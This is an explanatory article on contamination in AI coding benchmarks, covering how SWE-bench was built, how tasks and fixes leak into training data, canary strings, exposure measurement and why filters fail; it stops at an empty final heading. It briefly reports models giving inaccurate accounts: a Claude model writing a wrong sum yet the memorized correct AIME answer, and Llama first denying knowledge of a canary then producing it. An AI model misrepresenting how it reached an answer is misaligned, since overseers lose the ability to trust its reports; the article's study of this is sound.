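# Benchmark contamination in AI coding tests: canary strings, new tasks and the difference between recalling a fix and working it out

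## How coding benchmarks are built and how their answers leak into training

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers use to measure how well an AI model writes software. Each task comes with automatic tests, and the model's pass rate is the share of tasks for which its code passes every test. Developers regularly publish pass rates when they announce a new model, and readers take them as a measure of skill, assuming that the model has not seen the tasks before. But language models learn from vast amounts of text and code from the internet, and benchmark makers often draw their tasks from the same public websites. If a task or its solution was in the training data, a pass may reflect memory rather than the ability to work out a fix. Researchers call this problem contamination.

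In early benchmarks such as HumanEval and MBPP, models write short, self-contained Python functions. Newer benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, the best known, use real bugs from software projects. Understanding them requires a little of the vocabulary that programmers use when they work together.

A repository holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. Many open-source projects, whose code anyone may read, keep their repositories on the website GitHub. Each recorded change, called a commit, has its own identifier, so anyone can restore the project to its state at that point. An issue is a bug report or feature request. To resolve it, a programmer opens a pull request, which contains a proposed change, its discussion and usually its tests. If the project's maintainers accept the change, they merge it into the code. The test suite is a set of small programs that run parts of the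 project and compare the results with the expected ones, so that developers notice when a change breaks something. A patch is a text file that lists the lines to remove and add.

### One task from start to finish

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned merged pull requests into tasks for language models. One example in the paper comes from Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. The task's name, astropy-14365, contains the number of the original pull request.

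The issue concerns QDP files, a plain-text format for tables. A user complains that Astropy accepts QDP commands only in capital letters, although the QDP program itself ignores case and many people type these files by hand. The user's example is a two-line file that begins with "read serr 1 2". Astropy should load it as a table with error values, but it stops with an unrecognized-line error.

The model receives this text and the repository as it stood just before the fix. It does not receive the gold patch, the reference solution that Astropy's developers merged. The gold patch changes two lines in one file. On the first line, the developers added a flag that makes a search pattern ignore capitalization. The second line compares a table entry with "NO", which marks a missing value, and the developers made it convert the entry to capitals first.

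The model does not see the grading tests either. One is a fail-to-pass test, which fails on the old code and passes with the gold patch, so it checks that the bug is gone. The other eight are pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after the fix and check that nothing else broke. The grading program restores the old version of the repository, installs it, adds the tests from the pull request, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. The model gets credit only if all nine pass.

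Claude 2, a model that Anthropic released in 2023, failed this task. It changed the search pattern from capitals to lowercase. The new pattern matched the example in the issue but no longer matched files in capitals, so the patch failed the new test and broke tests that had passed before. The tests check only what the code does, so a patch that looks nothing like the gold patch can pass, and so can one that a model copied from memory.

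### The making of SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified

Jimenez and colleagues started with 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed test files. They then ran each candidate's tests with and without the gold patch. They discarded tasks that did not install properly, tasks in which no test went from failing to passing, and tasks whose tests called functions introduced by the gold patch, since a solver would be unlikely to guess the names. This left 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from Django, a web framework. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the repository has 438,000 lines of code and the gold patch changes about 33 lines.

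Jimenez and colleagues cut comments written after the first commit of the pull request, so that the task description would not give away the solution. They were less worried about leaks through training data. Claude 2, the best model at the time, solved 1.96% of the tasks, or 4.8% when it was given the files that needed editing. In this easier setting, most models did about equally well on issues from before and after the start of 2023, so the researchers concluded that models were unlikely to succeed by reproducing a later version of the repository. The comparison could not show much, because scores were so low that Claude 2 solved only about 11 of the 244 SWE-bench tasks from 2023.

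A more pressing problem in 2024 was that many tasks were unfair. In one, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the hidden test required a warning with the exact wording that the developers had settled on while discussing the pull request, but the issue didn't mention a warning. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company therefore worked with the benchmark's makers to have 93 Python developers screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a correct solution. OpenAI removed any task that received even one rating of 2 or more or had another major flaw. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% overall. From the remainder, it selected 500 tasks, taking as many of the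 longest ones as it could and drawing the rest at random. Its model GPT-4o solved 33.2% of this subset, called SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% of the full benchmark.

The screening made the tasks fairer, but they were still public. OpenAI warned in the same announcement that models trained on internet text "are likely to be contaminated on the tasks". Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, that nearly half come from Django, and that five repositories supply more than 80%. Later models could therefore have learned from years of public discussion of these few projects.

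### Routes into the training data

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's tasks, solutions or close copies of them. In *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) use the word somewhat more broadly, for any training procedure that means a benchmark is no longer unseen. They describe three routes to contamination, with evidence from HumanEval and MBPP.

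In the simplest kind of leakage, the benchmark itself is in the training data. Matton and colleagues searched GitHub for every HumanEval task and found each one at least 43 times, with a median of 99, often in exact copies of the whole dataset. A developer who collects code from GitHub will therefore pick up some of these tasks unintentionally. Filters catch only some of them. Most filters look for matching text, which works poorly for code because renaming a variable doesn't change what a program does, while changing one keyword can turn the task into a different one. Tasks can also leak later, when outsiders test a commercial model by sending it the benchmark. If the company saves a sample of its traffic for future training, that sample may include the tasks, sometimes reworded. When Matton and colleagues cut HumanEval tasks short until the instructions were ambiguous, one commercial system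 still returned the exact reference solution.

SWE-bench answers can leak directly into training data without a copy of the benchmark. Any snapshot of Astropy from after the merge contains the two corrected lines, and the pull request shows them next to the lines they replaced. Brand and Denain note that there are also public training datasets of GitHub issues and pull requests.

Benchmark tasks can also leak indirectly through synthetic data, which consists of training examples written by another model. Developers use hundreds of thousands of such examples to improve coding skills. If the model that writes them has seen HumanEval, or is given benchmark tasks as samples, the new data can contain reworded near-copies. Matton and colleagues found close equivalents of many HumanEval tasks in evol-instruct, a popular synthetic dataset of 110,000 examples. When they added this dataset to the training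 of a model made by their employer, Cohere, its HumanEval score rose by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%. Its score did not change on Less Basic Python Problems (LBPP), a set of 161 tasks that they had people write from scratch. This fits leakage, but the researchers also note that the range of short beginner-level problems is limited, so a large enough dataset will cover most of them by accident. LBPP is also harder, so what evol-instruct teaches may not be enough to solve more of its tasks.

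The last route is model selection, which needs no copied text. Developers save many versions of a model during training, and if they keep choosing the one with the best HumanEval score, they select for whatever helps on HumanEval, including luck. Matton and colleagues liken this to p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives a publishable result. Their evidence is that some models rank clearly higher on the old benchmarks than on LBPP. Mistral Large, for example, came first on HumanEval and fifth on LBPP. This is the weakest of their findings, because scores on the two benchmarks correlate strongly overall and the gap between fifth and third place on LBPP is only about six of 161 tasks. The researchers also couldn't observe how other companies pick their models.

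Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) ask in *Benchmark Contamination* which safeguard each kind of contamination gets past, so that someone who has applied a safeguard can tell which threats remain.

| Type | What reaches the model | How it can arise with SWE-bench | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The task itself, in any form | A copy of the benchmark in a collection of web pages | Keeping the tasks unpublished, or filtering them out |
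| Derivative | The material from which the makers built the task | The public issue and pull request | Control over where the source material comes from |
| Temporal | Events after the moment in which the task is set | Release notes that describe the fix | Tasks whose outcome was still open at the training cutoff |
| Distributional | The general pattern of the tasks | Large numbers of similar small bug fixes | Altered or regenerated tasks that require the same skill |
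| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | A fix left behind in the repository's history | Isolating the test and reviewing the record of the run |

The training cutoff in the table is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing, according to its developer. Unlike the others, the acquired type (run-time leakage) depends on how someone runs the test and not on what the model learned beforehand.

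Angulo and colleagues' main conclusion is that a held-out set, the part of a benchmark that its makers do not publish, protects only against direct contamination. Even if Jimenez and colleagues had kept all 2,294 SWE-bench tasks private, the fixes would still be on GitHub. Every task adapted from an existing public pull request has this weakness from the start.

The scheme is new, and its categories are less clear-cut in practice than in the table. Two outside annotators who applied it to published system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports often disagreed, especially about whether the acquired type was relevant to a document. None of the 38 documents in the final count addressed all five types. The table also has no row for selection by benchmark score, the last of Matton and colleagues' routes.

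### Degrees of prior exposure

Whether a model has "seen" a task is not a yes-or-no matter. Exposure comes in degrees, and the Astropy bug can illustrate them.

In the strongest case, the model has memorized the patch verbatim and can write out the two corrected lines without seeing the issue or the repository. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes a case in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash received little more than the identifier of a Django task and returned the gold patch, down to the line numbers.

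Remembering only the idea of the fix is less damaging than remembering its text, but it still damages the test. A model might not have stored any of the text but still remember that the developers solved the QDP problem with a case-ignoring flag and also changed how the code treats "NO". The second change is valuable to remember because the issue never mentions "NO", so a solver would otherwise have to discover it by reading the code.

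In *Keep Evaluation Fair* (2026), researchers produced this kind of memory on purpose by training DeepSeek-Coder, an openly available coding model, on a quarter of the tasks from two benchmarks. They then compared its answers from before and after the training. On one task, its code was still wrong but closer to the reference solution. On another, it went from wrong to right, but used a different variable name from the reference and added a check. All the existing detection methods they tried for comparison missed the second case. A search for copied text would therefore understate how much a model has taken from the answers.

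Familiarity with the repository is further down the scale. In this case the model retains nothing of this particular fix but has learned how Astropy organizes its file readers, what its developers call things and where they put their tests. General programming knowledge, such as the fact that Python's search patterns have a flag for ignoring case, is at the bottom. Nobody regards that as contamination, because programmers are expected to have it and a benchmark that penalized it would measure nothing useful.

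Remembering the patch or the idea behind it clearly spoils the test, because either one gives the model the answer it was meant to find. Familiarity with the repository is harder to judge. Brand and Denain count it against SWE-bench Verified because most software engineers work on private code that no model has trained on, so results from famous open-source projects may overstate the models' ability. But an engineer who has maintained Django for ten years also fixes its bugs faster than a newcomer, and people don't consider that cheating. Someone who wants to use a model on Django also gets the full benefit of its familiarity with the code.

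Angulo and colleagues count prior access as contamination only if it lets a model reach the score by some means other than the ability that the score is supposed to show. For example, familiarity with Django is part of the ability if a developer claims that a model can fix bugs in well-known Python projects, but it inflates the score if the claim is that the model can fix bugs in code it has never seen. Published pass rates seldom come with a claim precise enough to tell which case applies, which is probably why the dispute persists.

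A model learns a repository from whatever versions its developer collected, and any version from after a fix includes that fix. A model trained in 2025 that knows Astropy well therefore knows a version in which the QDP reader already ignores case.

A Django task in OpenAI's 2026 analysis is a borderline case between background knowledge and memory of the fix. The hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning mentions that such a parameter may have been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2. OpenAI traces this to Django's release notes, which any attentive user of the framework might have read. It looks like harmless background knowledge, but in this task it supplied the missing part of the answer, so it belongs with memory of the fix. The case also shows that memory helps most in tasks whose descriptions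 leave out something the tests require.

### What depends on the scores

Companies use coding scores both to advertise their models and to judge how dangerous those models might be. OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in 2024 as part of its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy for tracking abilities that could lead to severe harm. The ability to complete software tasks without help was a key component of the framework's "Medium" risk level for model autonomy, and SWE-bench was one of several tests used to determine the rating. A later version of the framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

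These ratings affect what a company does before a release. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI rated the three models of that family "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk but below that threshold for self-improvement, and matched the safeguards to the ratings. OpenAI was rewriting the policy itself in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 but still relies on coding tests. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases, which are a developer's arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

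Contamination raises scores, so a developer who takes them at face value will tend to overrate a model and be more careful than necessary. Unfair tests lower the same scores, as OpenAI found in 2024, and a single pass rate does not show how large each error is. A developer who has learned to distrust high scores may also mistake a real gain in ability for memorization. When the score feeds into a safety threshold, this is more dangerous than overrating the model.

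## How a canary string marks a benchmark

A canary string is a unique random identifier that the makers of a benchmark put in every file they publish. Developers who collect training data from the web can search for the string and drop the files that contain it. Without it, they usually can't tell which files belong to a benchmark, because a HumanEval task looks like any other Python function and a gold patch looks like any other patch. If some marked files end up in the training data anyway, the model may learn the string. Nobody could guess it, so an auditor who gets the model to produce it knows that something leaked. The name refers to the canaries that coal miners used to detect poisonous gas.

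### The BIG-bench string

According to the blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, researchers began marking benchmarks with canary strings in 2022, starting with BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. They wanted every BIG-bench task and any discussion of the benchmark to include the same hexadecimal string, so that developers could filter both from training data. BIG-bench also contains a task called `training_on_test_set`, which checks after the fact whether a model's training data included BIG-bench, according to *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), a review of 24 AI benchmarks.

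Other benchmark makers soon created their own canaries, many of which contain the whole BIG-bench string. A developer who searches for that string also finds these longer ones, which protects a small benchmark even if the developer has never heard of it. Some bloggers who write about AI evaluations have also put the BIG-bench string in their posts.

Reusing the BIG-bench string helps with filtering but makes detection less precise. Several models have reproduced the string, including GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, but so many pages now carry it that reproducing it proves only that some marked document was in the training data. That document could have been a BIG-bench task, a task from another benchmark or a blog post without any tasks. Benchmark makers who borrow the string should add a random part of their own, and auditors should test for that part.

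### Filtering the training data

Suppose a team is about to publish 100 coding tasks. The team generates one canary string, usually a GUID (globally unique identifier), which is 32 hexadecimal digits in five groups separated by hyphens. It adds this string to every file, typically in a comment with a request that developers not train on the data. An AI developer's crawler later downloads the team's repository, along with copies that other people have made. Before training starts, the developer's software searches the downloaded documents for known canary strings and removes any that contain one.

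Searching for the canary is much easier than searching for the tasks themselves. Unlike a text-matching filter, it still works after someone has renamed every variable, as long as the comment containing the canary survives. It can also find text that a developer would be unlikely to look for. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* gives the example of a blog post that shows a model's reasoning on benchmark problems. If the blogger included the canary, the filter removes the post even if it doesn't quote any of the tasks.

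The filter judges each document separately, so a canary only on the repository's front page would do little good. If a crawler stored each file as its own document, the filter would remove the front page and keep the tasks. Reuel and colleagues therefore give a benchmark full marks on this criterion only if the identifier is in all relevant files, including the main evaluation code and every public prompt or data file.

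They give the same credit to makers who encrypt the test files and publish the key. An ordinary crawler then collects only unreadable text, whether or not the developer runs a filter. Ordinary compression doesn't protect the files as well, because some crawlers unpack compressed files automatically. But anyone who decrypts the files can repost them in readable form. If the files also contain a canary, the reposted copies still carry it.

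### The files of a coding task

A coding task is a folder of files, and each file can leak something different. Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, a benchmark of 113 long software tasks in five programming languages, has a typical layout.

| File or folder | Contents | What a model could learn from an unmarked copy |
|---|---|---|
| `instruction.md` | The prompt that the agent sees | The problem |
| `task.toml` | The repository, starting commit, language and resource limits | Which version of which project the task uses |
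| `environment/` | Instructions for building the isolated environment in which the agent works | Little beyond the setup |
| `tests/` | The hidden tests and the grader's settings | The exact behavior that earns a pass |
| `solution/` | The reference solution | The answer |

The agent can't see the tests or the solution while it works, but anyone who downloads the benchmark gets both, so these two folders need a canary most. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents that work through a text-based command line, needs the same protection. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, each of the benchmark's 89 tasks has its own environment, a human-written solution and tests that check the environment's final state.

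The string is easy to add in most of these formats. It can go in a comment in Python and configuration files, or above the first change in a patch, where programs that apply the patch ignore it. JSON, a common data format, doesn't allow comments, so the string needs its own data field.

If the prompt file, `instruction.md`, contains the canary and the test program passes the file on unchanged, the model reads the string during every test. The model may then repeat the string in its answer even if the benchmark never leaked into its training data, and a line about benchmark data also reveals that it is taking a test. But transcripts of the run will contain the canary too, so a developer can filter them out if someone posts them online. One compromise is to keep the string in the published file, have the test program remove it before sending the prompt, and add it back to any transcript that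 the testers publish.

A canary can only protect files that the benchmark's makers control, so the fix in Astropy's own repository would stay unmarked. This is why Angulo and colleagues list canaries as a safeguard against direct contamination but not against derivative contamination. Canaries can do more for a benchmark like DeepSWE. According to the research organization Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's tasks from scratch and never merged them into the original projects, so at release the solutions exist only in files that Datacurve can mark.

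### Asking a model for the string

The simplest way to use a canary as a detector is to give the model the words that come before the identifier and let it continue, or to ask directly for the benchmark's canary. If the model writes the correct string, an auditor can practically rule out a lucky guess.

A GUID has 128 bits. In version 4, the random kind, the format fixes six of them and a random number generator sets the other 122, so there are 2¹²², or about 5.3 × 10³⁶, possible strings. A program that made a billion different guesses every second for a billion years would have about a 6 in a trillion chance of finding the right one. Reproducing even part of the string is good evidence that a model has seen it. The first eight digits contain 32 random bits, so a model that has never seen them has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of getting them right on one attempt.

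The auditor still has to rule out sources other than training. A model with a search tool can look up a public canary, and a user may have pasted a benchmark file into the conversation. If the model reproduces the canary without such a source, the string was in its training data. But the model may not remember any of the tasks, since a repeated identifier may be easier to memorize than a long patch that appears once.

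A model's failure to produce the string is much weaker evidence that it is uncontaminated. The model may have seen the canary too rarely to recite it, or its developer may have trained it to refuse such requests. Filtering can also hide contamination. If a developer removes every marked document but keeps unmarked copies of the same tasks, the model will be contaminated without ever having seen the canary. Angulo and colleagues make the general point that detection can establish that a problem exists but can never rule one out.

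### Comparing probabilities

A model can retain traces of a string that it would never write out on its own. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) developed a way to measure these traces in *The Secret Sharer*. They were concerned with privacy rather than benchmarks, because a model trained on people's emails might reveal a credit card number. They planted random strings in training data and measured how well the model remembered them.

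In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model on five megabytes of financial news, to which they had added the sentence "The random number is 281265017". A language model assigns a probability to any text, so they could compare the probability of this sentence with that of the same sentence containing any other nine-digit number. Of the billion possible numbers, the planted one was the most likely, about 15 times as likely as the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit. Someone who just let the model continue the sentence would probably have missed this, because the most likely first digit was 0 and the planted number starts with 2.

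An auditor who tests whether a GUID was in a model's training data should compare the model's probability for it with those for random GUIDs of the same version. A model's probability for a sentence depends mostly on how natural the sentence is. Any decent model of English gives "Mary had a little lamb" a higher probability than a string of unrelated words, whichever of them was in its training data. Random GUIDs of the same version don't differ in this way, so if the model gives one a clearly higher probability than the others, it was probably in the training data.

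Carlini and colleagues turn the ranking into a single number, called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true string)

The formula measures how much the model would help someone guess the string. Without the model, a guesser has to try half of the candidates on average. A guesser who has the model can try the candidates in the order of likelihood the model gives them, starting with the most likely, so the number of guesses equals the true string's rank. The researchers divide the first number by the second and take the logarithm, so each additional bit of exposure means half as many guesses. They drop a constant of 1 for simplicity.

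For example, an auditor might mix the true canary with 1,023 random alternatives, making 1,024 candidates. The base-2 logarithm of 1,024 is 10, and the logarithm of rank 1 is 0. If the true string ranks first, its exposure is therefore 10 − 0 = 10 bits.

| Rank among 1,024 candidates | Exposure | Chance that an unseen string ranks at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 bits | 1 in 1,024 |
| 32 | 5 bits | 1 in 32 |
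| 512 | 1 bit | 1 in 2 |
| 1,024 | 0 bits | Certain |

Each bit halves the probability of getting the result by luck. A 1 in 1,024 chance is small for one model, but an auditor who tests 100 clean models this way has about a 9% chance of seeing at least one rank the canary first. With a million candidates, that chance falls to about 1 in 10,000.

The number of candidates also limits the score. The highest possible exposure is 10 bits with 1,024 candidates and about 30 bits with a billion, so exposure values are comparable only when the candidate sets are the same size. No auditor can score all 2¹²² GUIDs, so auditors score a sample. A strongly memorized canary will usually rank first in any sample, and the auditor can't tell whether it did so narrowly or by a wide margin. Carlini and colleagues address this by fitting a smooth curve to the sampled strings' scores and estimating how many untested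 strings would score better than the canary. In their experiment with nine-digit numbers, the curve matched the real distribution almost perfectly. But for a canary far ahead of the rest, the estimate depends on the outer end of the curve, where the auditor has no samples to check it against.

Researchers still use the method. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) added secret codes to the examples used to fine-tune language models, then tested whether the models wrote the codes out and how probable the codes were under the models compared with other codes. The second test can detect slight increases in probability when the first finds nothing, but the auditor needs access to the model's probabilities. The first test requires only a chat window.

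### How often a model must see the string

How often a canary must appear in training data to leave a measurable trace varies widely. Carlini and colleagues tested Smart Compose, Google's model for completing sentences in emails, by planting canaries in its training data between one and 10,000 times. Canaries that appeared only once or a few times among a billion sequences left no measurable trace. After 10,000 insertions, exposure reached only 10 bits, which made the canary about 1,000 times as likely as a random phrase but still far too unlikely for the model to write. A translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs reached about the same exposure after one insertion and had completely memorized its canary after four.

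The researchers attributed the low values for Smart Compose to its large training dataset, because a model that goes through a small dataset many times also processes the canary many times. Training settings also matter. Two models they trained with different settings reached almost the same accuracy but differed greatly in how well they memorized the same canary.

These networks were small by today's standards, so their thresholds are a poor guide to current models. But the comparison suggests that a model is more likely to retain a benchmark canary than a single sentence in someone's email, because the canary is in every file of the benchmark and in every faithful copy. The privacy researchers planted their canaries themselves and knew how often each one appeared in the training data, so they could tell when a model had seen a string without retaining it. Benchmark makers and outside auditors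 lack that information, so if they measure an exposure near zero, they can't tell whether the model saw the string and didn't retain it or never saw it.

### A detector that allows for mistakes

A model may get a character wrong when recalling a canary. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a detector that allows for such errors. The benchmark tests whether AI agents treat people differently because of their names when they screen job applicants, assess loans or prioritize patients, but a coding benchmark could use the same detection method.

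Their 28-character canary consists of the benchmark's name, the word "CANARY" and six random hexadecimal digits, joined by hyphens. When someone submits results to the leaderboard, the detector searches all text in the submission for an exact match, ignoring capitalization and extra spaces. It then looks for near matches by comparing the canary with each stretch of 28 characters and counting the edits (characters added, removed or replaced) needed to turn one into the other. The similarity score is 1 minus the number of edits divided by 28. The detector flags any score of 0.85 or more, so it catches copies with up to four edits (four give 0.857 and five give 0.821).

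To check for false alarms, Morla and colleagues ran the detector on 528 texts that models had written without seeing the canary. It flagged none of them, and the highest similarity was 0.308. They also calculated that the chance of the token appearing at a given position in random text is about 2 in 10³⁴.

Both checks miss the most likely false alarm. Only the last six characters of the canary are random, and a model could predict the other 22 from the benchmark's name and the usual format of such tokens. If it then generated six digits at random, it would have about a 5% chance of getting at least two right, which is enough to stay within four edits. Using a full GUID as the random part would solve the problem.

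The researchers also use the canary's placement to distinguish two kinds of leak. They put it in the benchmark's public repository and in every held-out item, but not in the public test items. If a model reproduces the canary and its developer could have trained on the repository, they treat this as ordinary contamination. If the developer never had access to the repository, they conclude that the held-out set has leaked.

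The distinction is useful, but it depends on knowing what the developer collected, which is hard to establish for a public repository. Using different canaries for the repository and the held-out set would make this directly detectable. Leaving the string out of the public items also has a drawback, since a developer who filters for the canary will keep any copies of those items. Morla and colleagues call the canary "a tripwire, not a contamination test", and a model has little opportunity to write it during a normal run because the benchmark's standard answer is a yes-or-no decision and a score.

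### How many benchmarks carry a canary

Canaries are easy to add, but the available evidence suggests that most older benchmarks don't have them. Reuel and colleagues found in 2024 that only a few of the 24 benchmarks they studied used unique identifiers or encryption. They cite BIG-bench and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, as examples, but not HumanEval, which was also in their sample.

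This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many of the 24, including HumanEval, came out before the BIG-bench paper, when there was no canary convention to follow. The review is also older than DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, so it can't show how common canaries are in current coding benchmarks. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents in cybersecurity, recommends making canaries common practice in training data and in any material that an agent could use to cheat during a test.

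Braun notes in *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination from a model's internal activity, that canaries work well but that a benchmark's makers have to plan them before publishing it. OpenAI could add one to an older benchmark like HumanEval today, but the many copies already on GitHub would still lack it.

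## Why canary strings often fail

Researchers introduced canary strings for BIG-bench, but the benchmark still ended up in GPT-4's training data. Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) note in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* that OpenAI found the benchmark too compromised to use. OpenAI could search its own training data, but outsiders usually can't, so for most later models they have only been able to test whether the model produces the string when asked.

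Several models have reproduced the canary string. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B also produced it in an informal test. On Meta's website, the model searched the web for the answer. The tester then moved to a site that did not seem to give the model any tools. There it first wrote that it had no specific knowledge of the string, but it gave the correct value when the tester asked it to try.

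Models from four leading developers have therefore learned the string. Nobody seems to have published the same test of 2026 models, so it is unclear whether filtering has improved.

### What Anthropic and Google do about canaries

According to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic searched the training data for the BIG-bench canary string and a similar one from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit. It dropped documents that contained either string, or whole collections of associated documents. Nobody outside the company knows how the BIG-bench string still reached the model. Formatting may be part of the explanation. Anthropic writes that formatting differences let some evaluation documents get past its filters, and a line break in the middle of a canary would hide it from an exact search.

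Dave Orr, an AI product manager at Google DeepMind, has confirmed that Google does not filter for canaries. Its software searches for the benchmark questions themselves and removes text that includes them, whether or not a canary is nearby. Orr considers this stronger than canary filtering, but would use both if the decision were his.

*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* argues that Google's method is weaker because a developer can search only for questions from benchmarks it has thought of, while a canary filter also protects an obscure benchmark that has borrowed the BIG-bench string. It also predicts that Google will miss blog posts that show a model working through benchmark problems, and discussions of benchmark answers, such as ornithologists debating a question about hummingbirds. Orr replied that Google's filter should catch both, with or without a canary, and that Google designed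 it for this reason. When another reader doubted this, Orr answered that the filter was surely not perfect but "pretty good".

Orr's reply is convincing for pages that quote the question, since most people who copy a question don't copy the canary. It is less convincing for an ornithologist who gives the answer without repeating the question, but that ornithologist is unlikely to have added a canary either, so a canary filter would do no better. Orr did not address the stronger objection, about benchmarks missing from Google's list. The two filters miss different documents, and searching for a fixed string is one of the easiest checks to run, so developers have little reason not to use both.

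Outsiders can't measure how well Google's filter works. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) checked what 30 developers had published about how much test data their main models had trained on. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's main model at the time, a score of zero because Google had published too little about its method. A later model, Gemini 3 Flash, could return the gold patch for a Django task when given little more than the task's identifier, so at least one SWE-bench answer got past whatever filter Google used. The filter may still have worked as designed, because a program that searches for the text of a bug report would miss a code file that contains the fix but not that text.

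### Developers who don't look for the string

No law or technical barrier stops a developer from ignoring a canary string. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025), a survey, points out that the method depends on developers knowing about the markers and acting on them. It offers no protection against a developer who wants to train on benchmark data to raise its scores. Such a developer can delete the string with a single search-and-replace command and train on the rest. The model then learns the tasks but not the string that could have shown it was trained on them.

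Carelessness is probably a more common problem than cheating, but the two look the same to outsiders. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that only nine of the 30 developers had published enough for others to judge the overlap between training and test data. Four had released their training data, and five had published an analysis or a description of their filtering. More recently, Angulo and colleagues had outside annotators review 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports. Only 21% of these documents mentioned direct contamination, and only 5% fully reported what the testers had done about it. The sample is small, and half of the documents came from seven organizations, so these figures are only a rough guide to the industry.

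### Copies without the string

A canary string protects a copy of a benchmark only if the person who made the copy kept the string. Many people leave it out because they want only the problem and the answer. Someone may convert a benchmark into a table of tasks and solutions, for example, or paste a single function into a tutorial. Zhang and colleagues note that tasks circulate without the string both in benchmarks and elsewhere on the internet.

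Code can also lose its canary through normal use. Programs that apply a patch ignore the canary in it, so if someone applies the reference solution to a copy of the project and uploads the result, the corrected code is public and unmarked. Publishing the solutions a model wrote during a test has the same effect. Anthropic therefore asks people who use public benchmarks to attach canaries to the models' responses, and asks benchmark makers to attach them to the tasks.

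Testing a commercial model puts another copy of the task on the company's servers. If the test program removes the canary from the prompt so that it can't influence the model, the company receives an unmarked task that it can't easily recognize later. Jacovi and colleagues treat test data as compromised once a tester has sent it to a company that may train on its traffic. They recommend refusing to test such a model until the company lets users exclude their data. When they wrote, OpenAI guaranteed this for some API traffic but not for ChatGPT conversations. Few evaluators are likely to boycott a leading model, so a more practical step is to check the company's data terms before the first test.

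### Text that never carried the string

Other text reveals the answer without copying any benchmark file. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists paraphrases, solution fragments, discussion records and synthetic data, all of which can stay in the training data after a developer has removed the original questions. A translation of the task into Chinese, or of the solution into Java, is another example. None of these texts contains the canary unless someone deliberately adds it.

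Anthropic found such leftovers when it investigated a suspicious answer by Claude Opus 4.5 to a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. The task is to find the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple, write it as a fraction in lowest terms, and add the numerator and denominator. The model counted 27,904 suitable sets out of 32,768 but then wrongly subtracted one for the empty set. The resulting numbers, 27,903 and 32,768, add up to 60,671, but the model wrote that their sum was 237, the correct answer to the problem.

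Models can sometimes reason without writing down every step, so one answer with missing steps doesn't prove that the model remembered it. But memory is the likelier explanation here, because Anthropic searched the training data and found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and answers that other models had generated, all of which had survived its filters.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence for coding tasks in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They looked for what they call semantic duplicates, training examples that are worded differently from a test task but have the same logical core, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. The search covered all the data from the later stages of training and a 1%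 sample of the much larger first stage. They used software to find the examples closest in meaning to each benchmark task, then used a language model to judge whether each was a real duplicate.

Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. The researchers then tested the filters that AI developers have described to see how many of the duplicates these filters would remove.

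| Filter | Share of Codeforces duplicates removed | Share of MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's filter (shared sequences of 13 words or word pieces) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4's filter (shared runs of 50 characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested filters together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These percentages probably understate how well the filters work. Olmo 3's developers had already tried to remove benchmark tasks, so some of the easiest duplicates to catch were likely gone before the researchers started.

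Many of the duplicates may also have nothing to do with the benchmark. One MBPP task is to flatten a list of lists into a single list. This is a standard exercise, and many programmers have published solutions without having heard of MBPP. A model can learn the answer from these solutions, which carry no canary because nobody copied them from a marked file.

### Filters that delete the string and keep the text

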